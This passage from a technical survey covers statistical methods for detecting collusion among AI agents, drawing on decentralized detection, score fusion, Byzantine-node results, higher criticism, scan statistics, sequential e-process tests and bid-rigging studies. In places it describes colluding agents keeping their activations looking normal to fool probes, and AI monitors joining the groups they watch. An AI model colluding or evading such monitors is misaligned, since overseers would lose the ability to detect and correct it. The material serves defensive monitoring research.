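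Choosing the thresholds and the fusion rule is difficult for large systems. If each of n nodes has its own threshold, calculating the error rate means summing over 2ⁿ combinations of votes, which is over a million for twenty nodes. If the thresholds are identical, only the number of alarms matters, so the sum for twenty nodes has 21 terms. There are also many possible fusion rules. Viswanathan and Varshney count 168 for four nodes and 7,581 for five, even after excluding those in which an extra alarm could switch the system's alarm off. Designers often improve one node's threshold at a time while holding everything else fixed, but this can stop at a solution that no single change improves, even though a better one exists.

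Tsitsiklis proved that the problem becomes much simpler as the number of nodes grows. The probability of error then falls exponentially, at a rate called the *error exponent*. When the false-alarm rate is fixed, the term refers to the probability of missing the anomaly. With two states and one-bit messages, using the same threshold at every node achieves the best possible exponent. This is because the exponent is roughly an average of the nodes' contributions, which is highest when every node uses the threshold that contributes most. Tsitsiklis compares this to buying a large number of unreliable failure detectors, where the buyer should choose copies of the single best model. With more than two states, the nodes may need different rules, because a message that separates the first state from the second may be useless for separating the second from the third.

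Identical thresholds often work well for small systems too. *Some properties of optimal thresholds in decentralized detection* (Irving and Tsitsiklis, 1992) proves that using them causes no loss in performance for two sensors with independent, normally distributed observations, and Tsitsiklis reports that numerical experiments often find little or no loss.

However, a poorly chosen shared threshold can greatly reduce accuracy. In an example by Tsitsiklis, if each node reports whichever state makes its own data more probable, the error exponent can be smaller than the best one by an arbitrarily large factor. The better policy there is for each node to raise an alarm only for readings that never occur under normal conditions. Each node then misses most anomalies, but any alarm is conclusive, and with enough nodes at least one will raise an alarm when there is an anomaly.

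The theorem also assumes that the nodes' observations follow the same distribution in each state, so the anomaly has to affect every node in the same way. It doesn't cover two colluders among many honest agents, where adding nodes may mostly add noise.

### What scores preserve

A vote records only which side of the threshold a score fell on. In the four-monitor example, scores of 1.3 and 3 both become alarms, and the centre multiplies the likelihood ratio by 7 for each, although the correct factors are about 2 and 44. A score of 1.2 falls just below the threshold and becomes a silent vote, so the centre divides the ratio by 3 even though the score slightly favours the anomaly.

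If the nodes are independent in each state, they can avoid this loss by sending their likelihood ratios, which Tsitsiklis notes are sufficient statistics, so the centre can decide as well as it could with all the raw data. Sending a probability, as some designs do, is in effect a vote with many levels. A few levels may be enough, since in some numerical studies four or five possible messages performed almost as well as pooled data. In *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks*, Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues (2026) describe quantised decisions as the practical preference for wireless sensors, which have limited transmission power and bandwidth.

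In the next table, every method has a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. Taking the largest of the four scores is the same as the "any monitor" rule, since the largest score passes the threshold exactly when at least one score does.

| Method | Recall, four agents affected | Recall, two affected | Recall, one affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two votes, local threshold 1.28 | 91.6% | 57.1% | 19.8% |
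| Largest score, threshold 2.22 | 81.1% | 57.7% | 36.7% |
| Sum of the scores | 97.7% | 57.3% | 23.6% |

When all four agents are affected, adding the scores catches most of the anomalies that voting misses. When only two are affected, the sum does no better than the votes because it includes noise from the other two agents. The scores still contain more information than the votes. If the centre knew which two agents to suspect and added only their scores, recall would rise to 82.4%. Using only those two agents' votes, it would be 58.9% with the existing thresholds and about 73% with thresholds chosen for the purpose. It is therefore important to find a good way to combine scores when the affected agents are unknown. The same problem matters less for a centre that has only votes.

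Scores are also harder to interpret than votes. A probe's output is rarely a true likelihood ratio, so a score of 0.8 from one probe may be stronger evidence than 0.8 from another. The centre has to put the scores on a common scale before adding them, for example by working out how often an honest agent would score that high.

### Dependence between nodes

The Chair–Varshney rule multiplies the evidence from different nodes, which is correct only if the nodes err independently. AI agents often work on the same task, so their monitors may well make the same mistakes.

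Suppose that in 5% of cases, whether or not anything is wrong, an unusual task sets off all four monitors at once, while each monitor's overall recall stays at 70% and its overall false-alarm rate at 10%. Testing the monitors one at a time would not reveal the problem. But four simultaneous false alarms would now occur in one normal case in 20, compared with one in 10,000 if the monitors were independent. The centre would still treat four alarms as evidence of 2,401 to one, when the correct figure is about 5 to one. The false-alarm rate of the "at least two" rule rises only slightly, from 5.2% to 6.5%. Requiring more votes lowers it very little, since even requiring all four monitors to agree leaves a false-alarm rate of 5%.

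The rule can also give too little weight to a joint alarm from two monitors when their false alarms rarely coincide because different things set them off.

As a simple precaution, the centre can set its threshold using records of whole honest groups instead of calculating it from the monitors' separate error rates. If future groups resemble past ones, this gives the right false-alarm rate however the monitors depend on one another. But it doesn't make the weighted sum the best statistic.

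Kam, Zhu and Gray (1992), in *Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, worked out the best rule for correlated votes. It accounts for the correlation within every pair of votes, every triple and so on, and it reduces to the Chair–Varshney rule if all these correlations are zero. The number of correlations makes the rule difficult to use, since six nodes have 57 in each state and twenty have more than a million.

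Copulas offer a less demanding fix. The regular vine copulas mentioned earlier build the joint dependence from pairwise relations, some of them conditional on other nodes. Six nodes need 15 of these relations, and twenty nodes need 190. The centre can treat the weaker ones as independent, but it still has to choose a form for each of the others and estimate its strength. Records of normal operation may be enough to do this for normal conditions. For the anomaly, the centre would need many confirmed cases, which someone looking for collusion among AI agents is unlikely to have.

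Dependence also changes what the nodes should send. Tsitsiklis gives an example in which two sensors always observe the same number, which is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and higher numbers are stronger evidence of an anomaly. Each sensor can send one bit. With thresholds, the first might report whether the number is above 1 and the second whether it is above 2, and the centre then can't tell a 3 from a 4. If the first instead reports whether the number is in {1, 2} and the second whether it is in {1, 3}, the centre can always recover the number from the two bits. The second sensor's message makes no sense as a verdict, because it groups the weakest evidence with fairly strong evidence, and it is useful only in combination with the first sensor's message.

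The same is true of A and B, the two bidders who never quote the same price. If each bidder's monitor may send one bit after twenty contracts, a verdict on whether its own bidder looks suspicious is worthless, since the local likelihood ratio is always 1. Each monitor could instead report whether its bidder quoted low on the first contract. The two bits always differ if A and B are colluding, and differ half the time if they are honest, so a mismatch doubles the odds of collusion. Ten such bits from each monitor would multiply the odds by about a thousand if every pair differed. Decision-level fusion therefore fails on this example partly because each monitor sends a verdict, which is less useful here than a well-chosen piece of data.

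It is hard to find good rules for what each sensor should send. *On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems* (Tsitsiklis and Athans, 1985) studies two sensors that each send one bit. If their observations are independent given the true state, only threshold rules need checking. A sensor with 20 possible readings has 21 such rules, so two sensors have 441 pairs. Without independence, any division of the readings into two groups might be best, which leaves 2⁴⁰ pairs, or about a trillion.

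Tsitsiklis and Athans proved that deciding whether any pair of rules achieves a given error rate is *NP-complete*, which means that no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the number of readings unless P = NP. This holds even when a centre with both raw readings would never make a mistake, so the difficulty comes entirely from having to compress the readings separately. It also holds whether the fusion rule is fixed in advance or free to vary.

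The result applies to the worst case, and particular systems may be much easier. Tsitsiklis and Athans concluded that researchers should look for good approximations instead of exact solutions. One option is to use thresholds anyway, which Tsitsiklis thought might perform reasonably well in practice. That seems sensible for sensors whose noise is slightly correlated, but it would be a poor choice for A and B, because all the evidence is in the dependence between them.

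### Dishonest nodes

So far we have assumed that every node reports honestly. Engineers call a node *Byzantine* if it may send false reports, either because an attacker controls it or because its owner has an interest in the outcome.

In the four-monitor example, suppose that one monitor always reports the opposite of what it finds. The "at least two" rule's false-alarm rate then rises from 5.2% to 24.7%, and its recall falls from 91.6% to 84.1%. If the centre could identify this monitor, it could reverse the monitor's votes and restore both original rates.

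With enough dishonest nodes, the centre can learn nothing from the votes. Suppose each node has an independent 50% chance of being dishonest. Honest nodes raise an alarm in 70% of anomalies, and dishonest ones, which reverse their findings, in 30%, so the average is 50%. Under normal conditions, the rates are 10% and 90%, which also average 50%. The centre therefore receives the same mixture of votes in both states, and no fusion rule can distinguish them. *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (2013) proves that one half is the smallest share of dishonest nodes for which this can happen, given that all nodes are equally accurate and independent in each state. *Asymptotic Analysis of Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (Kailkhura, Han and colleagues, 2014) also derives the most damaging strategies for attackers who control too few nodes to make the votes completely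 uninformative.

The limit of one half assumes that dishonest nodes have no more information than honest ones. In 2009, Marano, Matta and Tong analysed a stronger attacker, which knows the true state according to *Distributed Inference with M-ary Quantized Data in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks* (2013). Such an attacker needs fewer nodes, because it never sends a correct report by inverting a mistaken finding. Suppose its nodes stayed silent in every anomaly and raised an alarm in every normal case. With the error rates of the four monitors, the reports would give the centre no information once the dishonest share reached 37.5%. This threshold rises towards one half as the honest nodes' error rates fall to zero. A 2013 survey by Vempaty, Tong and Varshney reviews this research.

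Real-valued scores can make the attack easier, because a dishonest node can report a score of any size, while its vote counts only once. In the four-monitor example, an anomaly that affects every agent raises the total of the four true scores by about 7.2 on average. If one monitor has access to the true state, it can subtract that amount from its own score whenever there is an anomaly, so that the sum has the same distribution in both states. *Consensus based Detection in the Presence of Data Falsification Attacks* (2015) derives a general condition for attackers to make the average of a combined real-valued statistic the same in both states. They can do this with fewer than half the nodes if they choose the size and frequency of their false reports well. Limiting how far any one score can move the total would reduce the danger, but it would also lose some of the information that made scores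 better than votes.

These results are about sensors that send false reports, and they can be misapplied to AI agents. In the standard model, the nodes observe something outside themselves, such as an aircraft, and some of them misreport it. Rose and colleagues put a probe on each agent, so the agent corresponds to the aircraft and the probe to the radar. The limit of one half therefore doesn't apply to colluding agents whose probes work. If all four agents collude and the probes work, the centre receives more evidence than if only two collude.

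The limit can apply if the centre relies on the agents' own reports, for example by asking each agent whether it has noticed collusion. It can also apply if the monitors are AI agents that might join the group they are supposed to watch. A colluding agent might also learn to keep its activations looking normal. The probe would still report its measurements accurately, but it would have lower recall for that agent, so the centre would give too much weight to the absence of an alarm.

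## Combining scores when only an unknown few collude

In the four-monitor example, a centre that knows which two agents to suspect can catch 82% of collusion cases by adding their scores. Without that knowledge, the best rule tried so far catches about 58%. Much of the theory of combining scores concerns how to recover part of that difference.

Suppose each of n agents has one score. If nobody colludes, the scores are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a group colludes, its members' scores rise by some amount, the *shift*, while everyone else's scores keep the same distribution. The centre doesn't know who is in the group, and usually doesn't know its size or the shift either. Since collusion takes at least two agents, there are 2ⁿ − n − 1 possible groups, which is every subset except the single agents and the empty set. That gives 11 groups for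 four agents, over a million for twenty, and about 10³⁰¹ for a thousand.

### The best-fitting group and the average over groups

If the centre suspects one group, it can multiply the members' likelihood ratios. The *generalised likelihood-ratio test* (GLRT) does this for every possible group and keeps the largest product. If the shift is unknown, it also uses whichever shift fits best. The alternative is to take a weighted average of these products over all groups, with weights that add up to 1.

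Suppose agents A, B, C and D have likelihood ratios of 9, 4, 0.5 and 0.3. The best-fitting group is A and B, whose ratios multiply to 36, while the average over all 11 groups of two or more agents is 7.5. The 36 overstates the evidence because the centre chose the group after seeing the scores, and some group will usually look suspicious by luck. The 7.5 is a genuine likelihood ratio if the 11 groups are equally likely, and the averaged test is then the best available by the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

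With equal weights, the centre doesn't even have to list the groups. If Λᵢ is the ratio for agent i, the ratios of all the groups add up to

Π(1 + Λᵢ) − 1 − ΣΛᵢ,

where Π means the product over all agents and Σ the sum. But equal weights are less neutral than they look. Among a thousand agents, more than 99% of the possible groups have between 450 and 550 members, so this average is in effect a bet that about half the agents collude.

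### The maximum and the gap

Rose and colleagues prove that two much simpler rules are GLRTs under particular assumptions.

Suppose the centre knows the distribution of honest scores, and collusion shifts the score of only one member of the group, by an unknown amount δ. For an agent with score s, the log likelihood ratio is δs − δ²/2. Its maximum is s²/2, at δ = s, or zero if s is negative, because δ cannot be negative. The likelihood is therefore always greatest when the shift is assigned to the agent with the highest score, so the GLRT reduces to comparing that score with a threshold. Rose and colleagues call this rule Peak Suspicion.

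Now suppose that exactly k agents collude and that their scores all rise by the same unknown amount. The centre knows k and the standard deviation, but not the honest mean. The best-fitting group then consists of the k highest scorers. If D is their average score minus the average of the rest, the log of the GLRT statistic is

k(n − k)D² / 2n.

For two colluders among four agents, this equals D²/2, so the test only has to compare the gap D with a threshold. Rose and colleagues call this rule Deception Split.

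Because the split rule looks only at differences, it is immune to anything that moves every score by the same amount. Suppose an unfamiliar task raises all four scores by 1 although everyone is honest. With thresholds that normally give a false-alarm rate of 5.2%, and the same shift of 1.81 as in the four-monitor example, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | False alarms on the unfamiliar task | Recall, two of four collude | Recall, all four collude |
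|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 65% | 57% | 98% |
| Maximum | 38% | 58% | 81% |
| Split | 5.2% | 31% | 5.2% |

The protection lowers the split rule's recall by almost half when two agents collude, because the rule has to estimate the honest level from the same four scores. If all four collude, the scores have no gap for the rule to find, and it raises an alarm no more often than it does for honest groups.

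Both theorems assume independent, normally distributed scores. Rose and colleagues make these assumptions for simplicity and say that scores generally won't be independent. They suggest that correlated scores would need reweighting by an estimate of their covariance.

### A thousand agents

With more agents, the choice of rule matters more. The next table gives recall for a thousand agents at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The last column gives results for a rule that raises an alarm when at least five scores exceed 3.02.

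| Colluders | Shift | Maximum | Sum | Five scores above 3.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 95% | 2% | 13% |
| 20 | 2 | 22% | 14% | 44% |
| 200 | 0.5 | 2.5% | 80% | 7% |

In 99% of honest groups, no score is above 4.26, so that is the threshold for the maximum. A colluder with a shift of 5 passes it 77% of the time, and both colluders stay below it in only about 5% of cases. The sum of a thousand honest scores has a standard deviation of √1000, or 31.6, so its threshold at the same 1% false-alarm rate is 73.6. Two colluders add only 10 to the sum, about a third of a standard deviation, which is too little to detect reliably.

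Two hundred weak colluders add 100 to the sum, so the sum passes its threshold four times in five. But each colluder has only about one chance in 12,000 of scoring above 4.26, the threshold for the maximum, so the maximum rule almost never detects them. For twenty colluders with a shift of 2, both rules do badly, and counting moderately high scores works better.

If the colluding members were known, adding up their scores would catch almost every case in all three rows. The missed cases are due entirely to not knowing which members collude. Which rule misses the fewest depends on the sizes of the group and the shift, which are also unknown.

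The sum also depends heavily on honest agents' scores being independent. If every pair of these scores had a correlation of 0.01, the sum's false-alarm rate would rise from 1% to 24%, because the effect of a tiny common cause adds up over a thousand agents. After resetting the threshold to restore the 1% rate, the sum would catch only about 8% of the cases with two hundred colluders, instead of 80%. The same correlation would hardly affect the maximum.

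### Higher criticism

The counting rule works well in the middle row because its cut-off of 3.02 suits that row. *Higher criticism* uses the data to set the cut-off. The name comes from a story the statistician John Tukey told his students in 1976, retold in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004). A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

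Tukey proposed measuring how far the number of significant results exceeds the number expected by chance, in standard deviations. For the psychologist this gives about −0.4. Donoho and Jin calculate the same quantity at many significance levels and take the largest value. Applied to agents, the method first turns each score into a *p-value*, the chance that an honest agent would score at least as high. If p₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest p-value, the statistic is

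HC = max over i of √n (i/n − p₍ᵢ₎) / √(p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎)).

The maximum is usually taken over at most the smallest half of the p-values. Two obvious colluders produce their largest excess of small p-values at a very strict significance level, and two hundred faint ones do so at a looser level, so one statistic can respond to either group.

Donoho and Jin prove that this works about as well as anything could when n is very large. They let the share of colluders shrink as n^(−β), with β between ½ and 1, and write the shift as √(2r log n). If r is above a boundary that depends on β, the likelihood-ratio test for the exact alternative eventually makes no errors. Below it, every test fails. The boundary is

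- β − ½ for β up to ¾;
- (1 − √(1 − β))² for larger β.

Higher criticism succeeds everywhere above this boundary without knowing β or r. The maximum succeeds only when r is above (1 − √(1 − β))², which is a stricter requirement when β is below ¾. With a million agents, the maximum is therefore as good as any test for up to about 30 colluders, and higher criticism has a modest advantage between 30 and 1,000. For 250 colluders, the smallest detectable shift according to the formulas is about 1.7 for higher criticism and 1.9 for the maximum. Fisher's method, which combines p-values by adding their logarithms, fails in this whole range for much the same reason as the sum.

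The proof also shows that, for weak signals in very large samples, the evidence is strongest at a cut-off of twice the shift. In one of Donoho and Jin's simulations, 1,000 of a million scores are shifted by 2.04. Half of the affected scores are above 2.04, but so are about 21,000 honest ones, and the excess is only 3.3 standard deviations. Above 4.07, 21 affected scores remain, compared with 23 honest ones expected by chance, and the excess is 4.3 standard deviations.

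This theory is less reassuring for a thousand agents, because the smallest p-value alone pushes the statistic above 10 in about 1% of honest groups. A false-alarm rate of 1% therefore needs a threshold at least that high, but the twenty colluders in the table produce an average excess of only 2.7 standard deviations at the 3.02 cut-off. To fix this, Donoho and Jin take the maximum only over p-values above 1/n, which they found valuable in moderate samples. However, this weakens the statistic against two strong colluders, because their p-values are nearly always below 1/1,000.

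The plain GLRT is a poor substitute in this setting. If it maximises over both the share of colluders and their shift, the statistic grows without limit as n increases, even when everyone is honest. The statistician Yuri Ingster avoided this by maximising over a finite list of alternatives that grows with n. According to *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013), higher criticism is much simpler and, unlike Ingster's test, doesn't require knowing how the affected scores are distributed.

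Higher criticism requires knowing the distribution of honest scores, although *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) describes tests for when that distribution is unknown but symmetric. Higher criticism also reaches the detection boundary in many problems where scores aren't normal. According to *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021), it is unclear whether this extends to cases where each node sends more than one score.

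### When only some groups are possible

Sometimes the centre can rule out most groups in advance. In *On combinatorial testing problems*, Addario-Berry, Broutin and colleagues (2010) study the case where the colluding group comes from a known list of groups, all of size K. They measure a test by its false-alarm rate plus its miss rate averaged over the listed groups. When the list contains every group of size K, the sum of all the scores is a near-optimal statistic if K is well above √n, where n is the number of agents. If K is well below √n, the sum of the K highest scores is near-optimal instead. With a thousand agents, the changeover is around 32 colluders.

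They also use a lower bound on error that depends only on how much two groups, drawn at random from the list, tend to overlap. If Z is the number of members in common and μ is the shift, then

false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − ½√(E[exp(μ²Z)] − 1),

where E means the average over random pairs of groups. For two unknown colluders among a thousand agents, with a shift of 2, the right-hand side is 0.76. So no rule, however clever, can catch a quarter of these cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%. *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems* (2026) returns to several of the same examples and derives the limits again by working out the overlaps more explicitly.

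Knowing which groups could collude can improve detection a lot. Suppose the thousand agents come in 500 known pairs, only partners can collude, and collusion shifts each partner's score by 3. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the centre detects 56% of cases if it adds the scores within each pair and takes the highest total, compared with 20% if it takes the highest single score.

Shortening the list of groups that might be colluding does not always make detection easier. Addario-Berry and colleagues construct a list on which detection is nearly hopeless and a longer list, containing the first, on which it is nearly certain. They average the miss rate over all the groups on a list, so adding many easy groups can lower the average even if the hard ones are still missed. A longer list never makes the hardest group easier to detect.

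Some lists are also hard to search. Suppose the centre has a score for every pair of agents, and collusion raises the score of every pair of colluders. Finding the best group then resembles the "hidden clique" problem, for which fast algorithms are known only when the group is fairly large. Addario-Berry and colleagues think an efficient test for their version is likely to be just as hard to find.

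### Scan statistics

A *scan statistic* searches many possible groups for the most anomalous one while allowing for their different sizes. Epidemiologists use scan statistics to find clusters of disease. Martin Kulldorff's spatial scan statistic, published in 1997, moves circles of varying size across a map and uses a likelihood ratio to compare cases inside each circle with those outside. *Spatial disease clusters* (1995) describes an earlier test for clusters of any size and illustrates it with leukaemia cases in upstate New York.

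Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, adapt the idea to AI agents. For a group of k agents, their statistic is

S = (average score in the group − average score of the rest) / √(1/k + 1/(n − k)).

The denominator is the standard deviation that the gap would have for a fixed group of honest agents. Without it, the scan would tend to favour groups that are very small or very large, because averages over a few agents vary more. Suppose six bidding agents have scores of 4.0, 2.4, 2.2, 0.1, −0.3 and −0.8:

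| Suspects | Gap | Size-adjusted gap S |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 3.28 | 2.99 |
| Top 2 | 2.90 | 3.35 |
| Top 3 | 3.20 | 3.92 |
| Top 4 | 2.73 | 3.15 |
| Top 5 | 2.48 | 2.26 |

The unadjusted gap is largest for the top scorer alone, but the adjusted gap is largest for the top three, which looks like the right group. If the standard deviation is 1, S²/2 equals the log ratio that Rose and colleagues derived for k colluders. The scan therefore extends the split rule to an unknown group size, as Rose and colleagues also do in an appendix.

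The table lists only five of the 62 possible groups that include at least one of the six agents and leave at least one out. None of the other 57 can rank above the best of these five. If a group excludes someone who scores higher than one of its members, swapping the two raises the average inside and lowers the average outside, without changing the group's size. The best group of each size therefore consists of the top scorers, so with n agents the centre only has to sort the scores and check n − 1 groups. For a thousand agents, that is 999 groups instead of about 10³⁰¹. *Fast subset scan for spatial pattern detection* (Neill, 2012) proved that many scan statistics, including Kulldorff's, allow this kind of shortcut. *Fast Generalized Subset Scan for Anomalous Pattern Detection* (McFowland, Speakman and Neill, 2013) presented a similar one for statistics that don't assume a particular distribution.

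Mohsin and Rahman also use a version for a centre that has estimated the distribution of colluders' scores. The centre calculates a likelihood ratio for each agent and adds the logarithms of the ratios above 1. This finds the best-fitting group without a search, because including an agent improves the fit exactly when its ratio is above 1.

### Evidence that accumulates over time

If the agents talk for many rounds, the centre has more evidence but also more chances to raise a false alarm. A test with a false-alarm rate of 1% per round would raise at least one false alarm in 63% of honest runs of 100 independent rounds. Rose and colleagues point out that the choice between maximum and sum also applies to combining scores across rounds. An agent's highest score so far is the best evidence if agents collude rarely but blatantly, while its total score is better if they collude faintly in nearly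 every round.

When collusion may start partway through, a simple total has another problem. Suppose a colluding agent's scores have a shift of 1. Its log likelihood ratio then averages −0.5 per round while it is honest and +0.5 once it colludes. After 50 honest rounds the total is about −25, and it takes another 50 rounds of collusion to get back to zero. *CUSUM*, a method that the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, avoids this by never letting the total fall below zero:

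Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ),

where ℓₜ is the log likelihood ratio for round t. The centre raises an alarm when C passes a threshold. Since honest scores will eventually pass any threshold by luck, designers of long-running systems usually aim for a tolerable average time between false alarms.

Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, from the 1940s, can limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole run. It multiplies the likelihood ratios as data arrive, and declares collusion if the product rises above 1/α or no collusion if it falls below β. The false-alarm rate is then at most α and the miss rate at most β. If the observations are independent and identically distributed, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer on average.

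For A and B, each contract that fits their alternating pattern multiplies the ratio by 1.9, as before. With α at 1%, the centre raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 100, which takes eight fitting contracts in a row.

The guarantee on false alarms comes from *Ville's inequality*. In gambling terms, it means that someone who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100. If the chance were higher, they could stop on reaching $100 and come out ahead on average, which is impossible with fair bets. When everyone is honest, the likelihood ratio behaves like this gambler's wealth, because its expected next value equals its current one. More generally, an *e-process* is a running measure of evidence whose expected value, when nothing is wrong, is at most 1 whenever the centre chooses to stop. The centre can therefore check an e-process after every round and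 still keep the false-alarm rate below α.

In this respect, averaging over groups is better than taking the best group. If the centre doesn't know which two of the six agents to suspect, it can average the running ratios of all 15 pairs. The average is still a fair bet, but A and B now need about 12 fitting contracts instead of eight. The largest of the 15 ratios is not a fair bet, because after a single contract it is 1.9 in 97% of honest groups, which makes its expected value about 1.8. Rose and colleagues warn that the guarantee may fail for both the generalised and the averaged ratio, but the averaged ratio keeps it when the honest distribution is known and the weights are fixed in advance.

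Most detectors output a score that isn't a likelihood ratio. Rose and colleagues give a recipe for these, in which a function called a *calibrator* turns a p-value into a bet. They prefer

F(p) = (1 − p + p log p) / (p (log p)²).

A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the gambler's wealth by about 4.5, one of 0.05 by 1.8, and one of 0.5 by 0.64. Four consecutive rounds with a p-value of 0.01 are enough to raise the wealth above 100. The bets are cautious because they must be fair without any model of how colluders behave.

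Rose and colleagues write the recipe as if a detector's score could go straight into F, but F falls as its input rises. A suspicion score of 0.99 in every round would halve the wealth each time, while a score of 0.01 would multiply it by 4.5, so the alarm would go off for the least suspicious agents. The centre must first convert each score into a p-value using honest runs. With m honest runs, it can use

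p = (1 + the number of honest runs that score at least as high) / (m + 1).

With 50 honest runs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, so no round can multiply the wealth by more than about 3, and an alarm takes at least five rounds. With 999 honest runs, two rounds can be enough.

The lower threshold β limits the miss rate only if the inverse of the wealth is an e-process when agents collude, and the recipe doesn't ensure this. A centre that uses a calibrator should therefore treat a low value as a lack of evidence of collusion rather than proof of innocence.

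The bets must also be fair given everything that happened in earlier rounds. If an odd but innocent task gives an honest agent a p-value of 0.05 in eight successive rounds, the wealth passes 100, even though all eight p-values reflect the same coincidence. Rose and colleagues leave testing sequential methods to future work.

For conversations of fixed length, Mohsin and Rahman use a simpler method. They record the peak of the group's risk score in each honest conversation and set the alarm threshold so that only 1% of those peaks exceed it. This method allows for dependence between rounds, much as a threshold set on whole honest groups allows for dependence, but it needs at least 99 honest conversations.

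## Correlation-based detection of relations between nodes

Combining scores works only if collusion changes at least one agent's own score. Correlation-based detection doesn't need this assumption, because it compares agents with each other.

Suppose two agents each choose one of two suppliers, North or South, in every round. Each chooses North half the time whether or not they collude, so neither agent's record alone contains evidence of collusion. But honest agents choose independently, so they match half the time, while colluders match 90% of the time. An alarm at 16 or more matches in 20 rounds has a false-alarm rate of 0.6% and a recall of 96%.

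That is fine for one suspected pair, but 1,000 agents form 499,500 pairs, and the same rule would flag about 2,950 innocent ones. The centre needs a stricter rule and therefore more rounds, though not many more. If it raises an alarm at 51 or more matches in 60 rounds, the expected number of innocent pairs flagged is below 0.01, and recall is still about 93%. For a million agents, which form about 500 billion pairs, 105 rounds are enough, with an alarm at 90 or more matches.

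The number of rounds grows slowly because each extra round reduces, by a roughly constant factor, the probability that an unrelated pair keeps matching the pattern by chance. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of agents, so in a large system computing time at the centre may become the limit before the amount of data does.

### Measures of dependence

Counting matches works for two options. For other kinds of data, the usual measures are these:

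| Measure | What it captures | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Whether two quantities rise and fall together | Many rounds |
| Mutual information | How much one agent's behaviour reveals about another's | Many rounds, especially with many options |
| Cosine similarity | Whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction | One snapshot, if the lists are long |
| Timing coincidence | How often two agents do the same thing at about the same time | Many time-stamped actions |
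| Change in the covariance matrix | Whether relations among all the nodes differ from an earlier period | Many rounds before and after |

Correlation runs from −1 to 1. If North counts as 1 and South as 0, agents that match 90% of the time have a correlation of 0.8. A and B, the two bidders who never quote the same price, have a correlation of −1. However, correlation only captures straight-line relations. If one agent picks −1, 0 or 1 at random and another always sends the square of that number, their correlation is 0 even though the first number determines the second.

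Mutual information would detect that dependence. Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, use it to compare agents' internal states. For two agents with behaviour X and Y, the formula is

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y),

where H is *entropy*, the average uncertainty about an outcome in bits. Each supplier choice has an entropy of 1 bit. Two honest choices together have 2 bits, but two colluding choices have only 1.47, so their mutual information is 0.53 bits per round. It would also be 0.53 if the agents matched only 10% of the time, since mutual information doesn't distinguish agreement from avoidance.

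The main drawback of mutual information is that small samples inflate its estimates. If two independent agents each choose among ten options, the usual estimate averages about a third of a bit after 200 rounds, although the true value is zero. To limit this bias, Riedl (2025) sorted each agent's numerical guesses into two categories in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*.

Cosine similarity treats two lists of numbers as arrows and measures the angle between them. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. A single snapshot can be informative because each list may have thousands of entries, whereas a single pair of supplier choices matches half the time by chance. The centre still needs a baseline for how similar honest agents usually are. Activation Alignment, one of the methods Rose and colleagues tested, looks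 for this general kind of relation between agents' activations.

A covariance matrix can reveal a group of nodes that are only weakly correlated. Suppose that 20 of 100 nodes begin to share a weak signal, which gives each pair among the 20 a correlation of 0.1. After 200 rounds, a search through all 4,950 pairs, with a 1% chance of any false alarm, would detect one of the group's pairs only about one time in eight. But the group has 190 such pairs, which together raise the variance along the first principal component from about 2.8 to about 3.7. A test with the same false-alarm rate would nearly always detect that increase. Lakhina and colleagues' method for network traffic instead looks for a single row of data that breaks the normal relations, and a single row cannot show that the relations themselves have changed, as they have in this example.

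*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) proposes combining mutual information across runs with timing and other signals, because every measure misses something. Its results are still placeholders.

### Rigged bids

Honest bidders often submit related bids, because a difficult job is expensive for everyone. Bajari and Ye (2003), in *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, worked out what should remain once an investigator has accounted for this. Under competition, bids should satisfy two conditions:

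- *Conditional independence*: given all the cost information that the firms can publicly observe, their bids are independent.
- *Exchangeability*: only costs matter, so if two firms swapped costs, they would also swap bids. A firm shouldn't bid less aggressively because a particular rival is present.

Bajari and Ye studied contracts for seal coating, a cheap way to extend the life of a road, in Minnesota and the Dakotas between 1994 and 1998. The data covered 495 contracts and 98 bidders. The owner of the largest firm had received a prison sentence for rigging bids in the 1980s, and the owners of two others had paid fines.

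For the 138 auctions with a usable cost estimate by an engineer, Bajari and Ye predicted each bid from the firm's distance to the site, how much of its capacity was already in use, its rivals' distance and capacity, and its experience in the state. They also gave each auction and each of the 11 largest firms its own baseline. The part of a bid that this regression can't explain is its *residual*. If two firms' residuals have correlation r over n joint auctions, then

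z = ½ log[(1 + r)/(1 − r)] × √(n − 3)

approximately follows a standard normal distribution when the bids are independent.

Of the 23 pairs of firms that bid against each other at least four times, four failed this test at the 5% level, when chance would produce about one failure. Only one of those four pairs, firms 2 and 4, had met often. Their correlation over 67 auctions was −0.52 (z = −4.7), which could be a sign of phony bidding, in which one firm deliberately bids high when it is the other's turn to win. The only pair to fail the exchangeability test was firms 2 and 5.

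The regression may have contributed to the negative correlation. Because each auction has its own baseline, the residuals in an auction must add up to zero. With three bidders, the most common number, this alone would give independent firms a correlation of about −0.5. But the two other pairs that met more than 60 times had correlations of only −0.15 and −0.19, so this effect can't fully explain the result.

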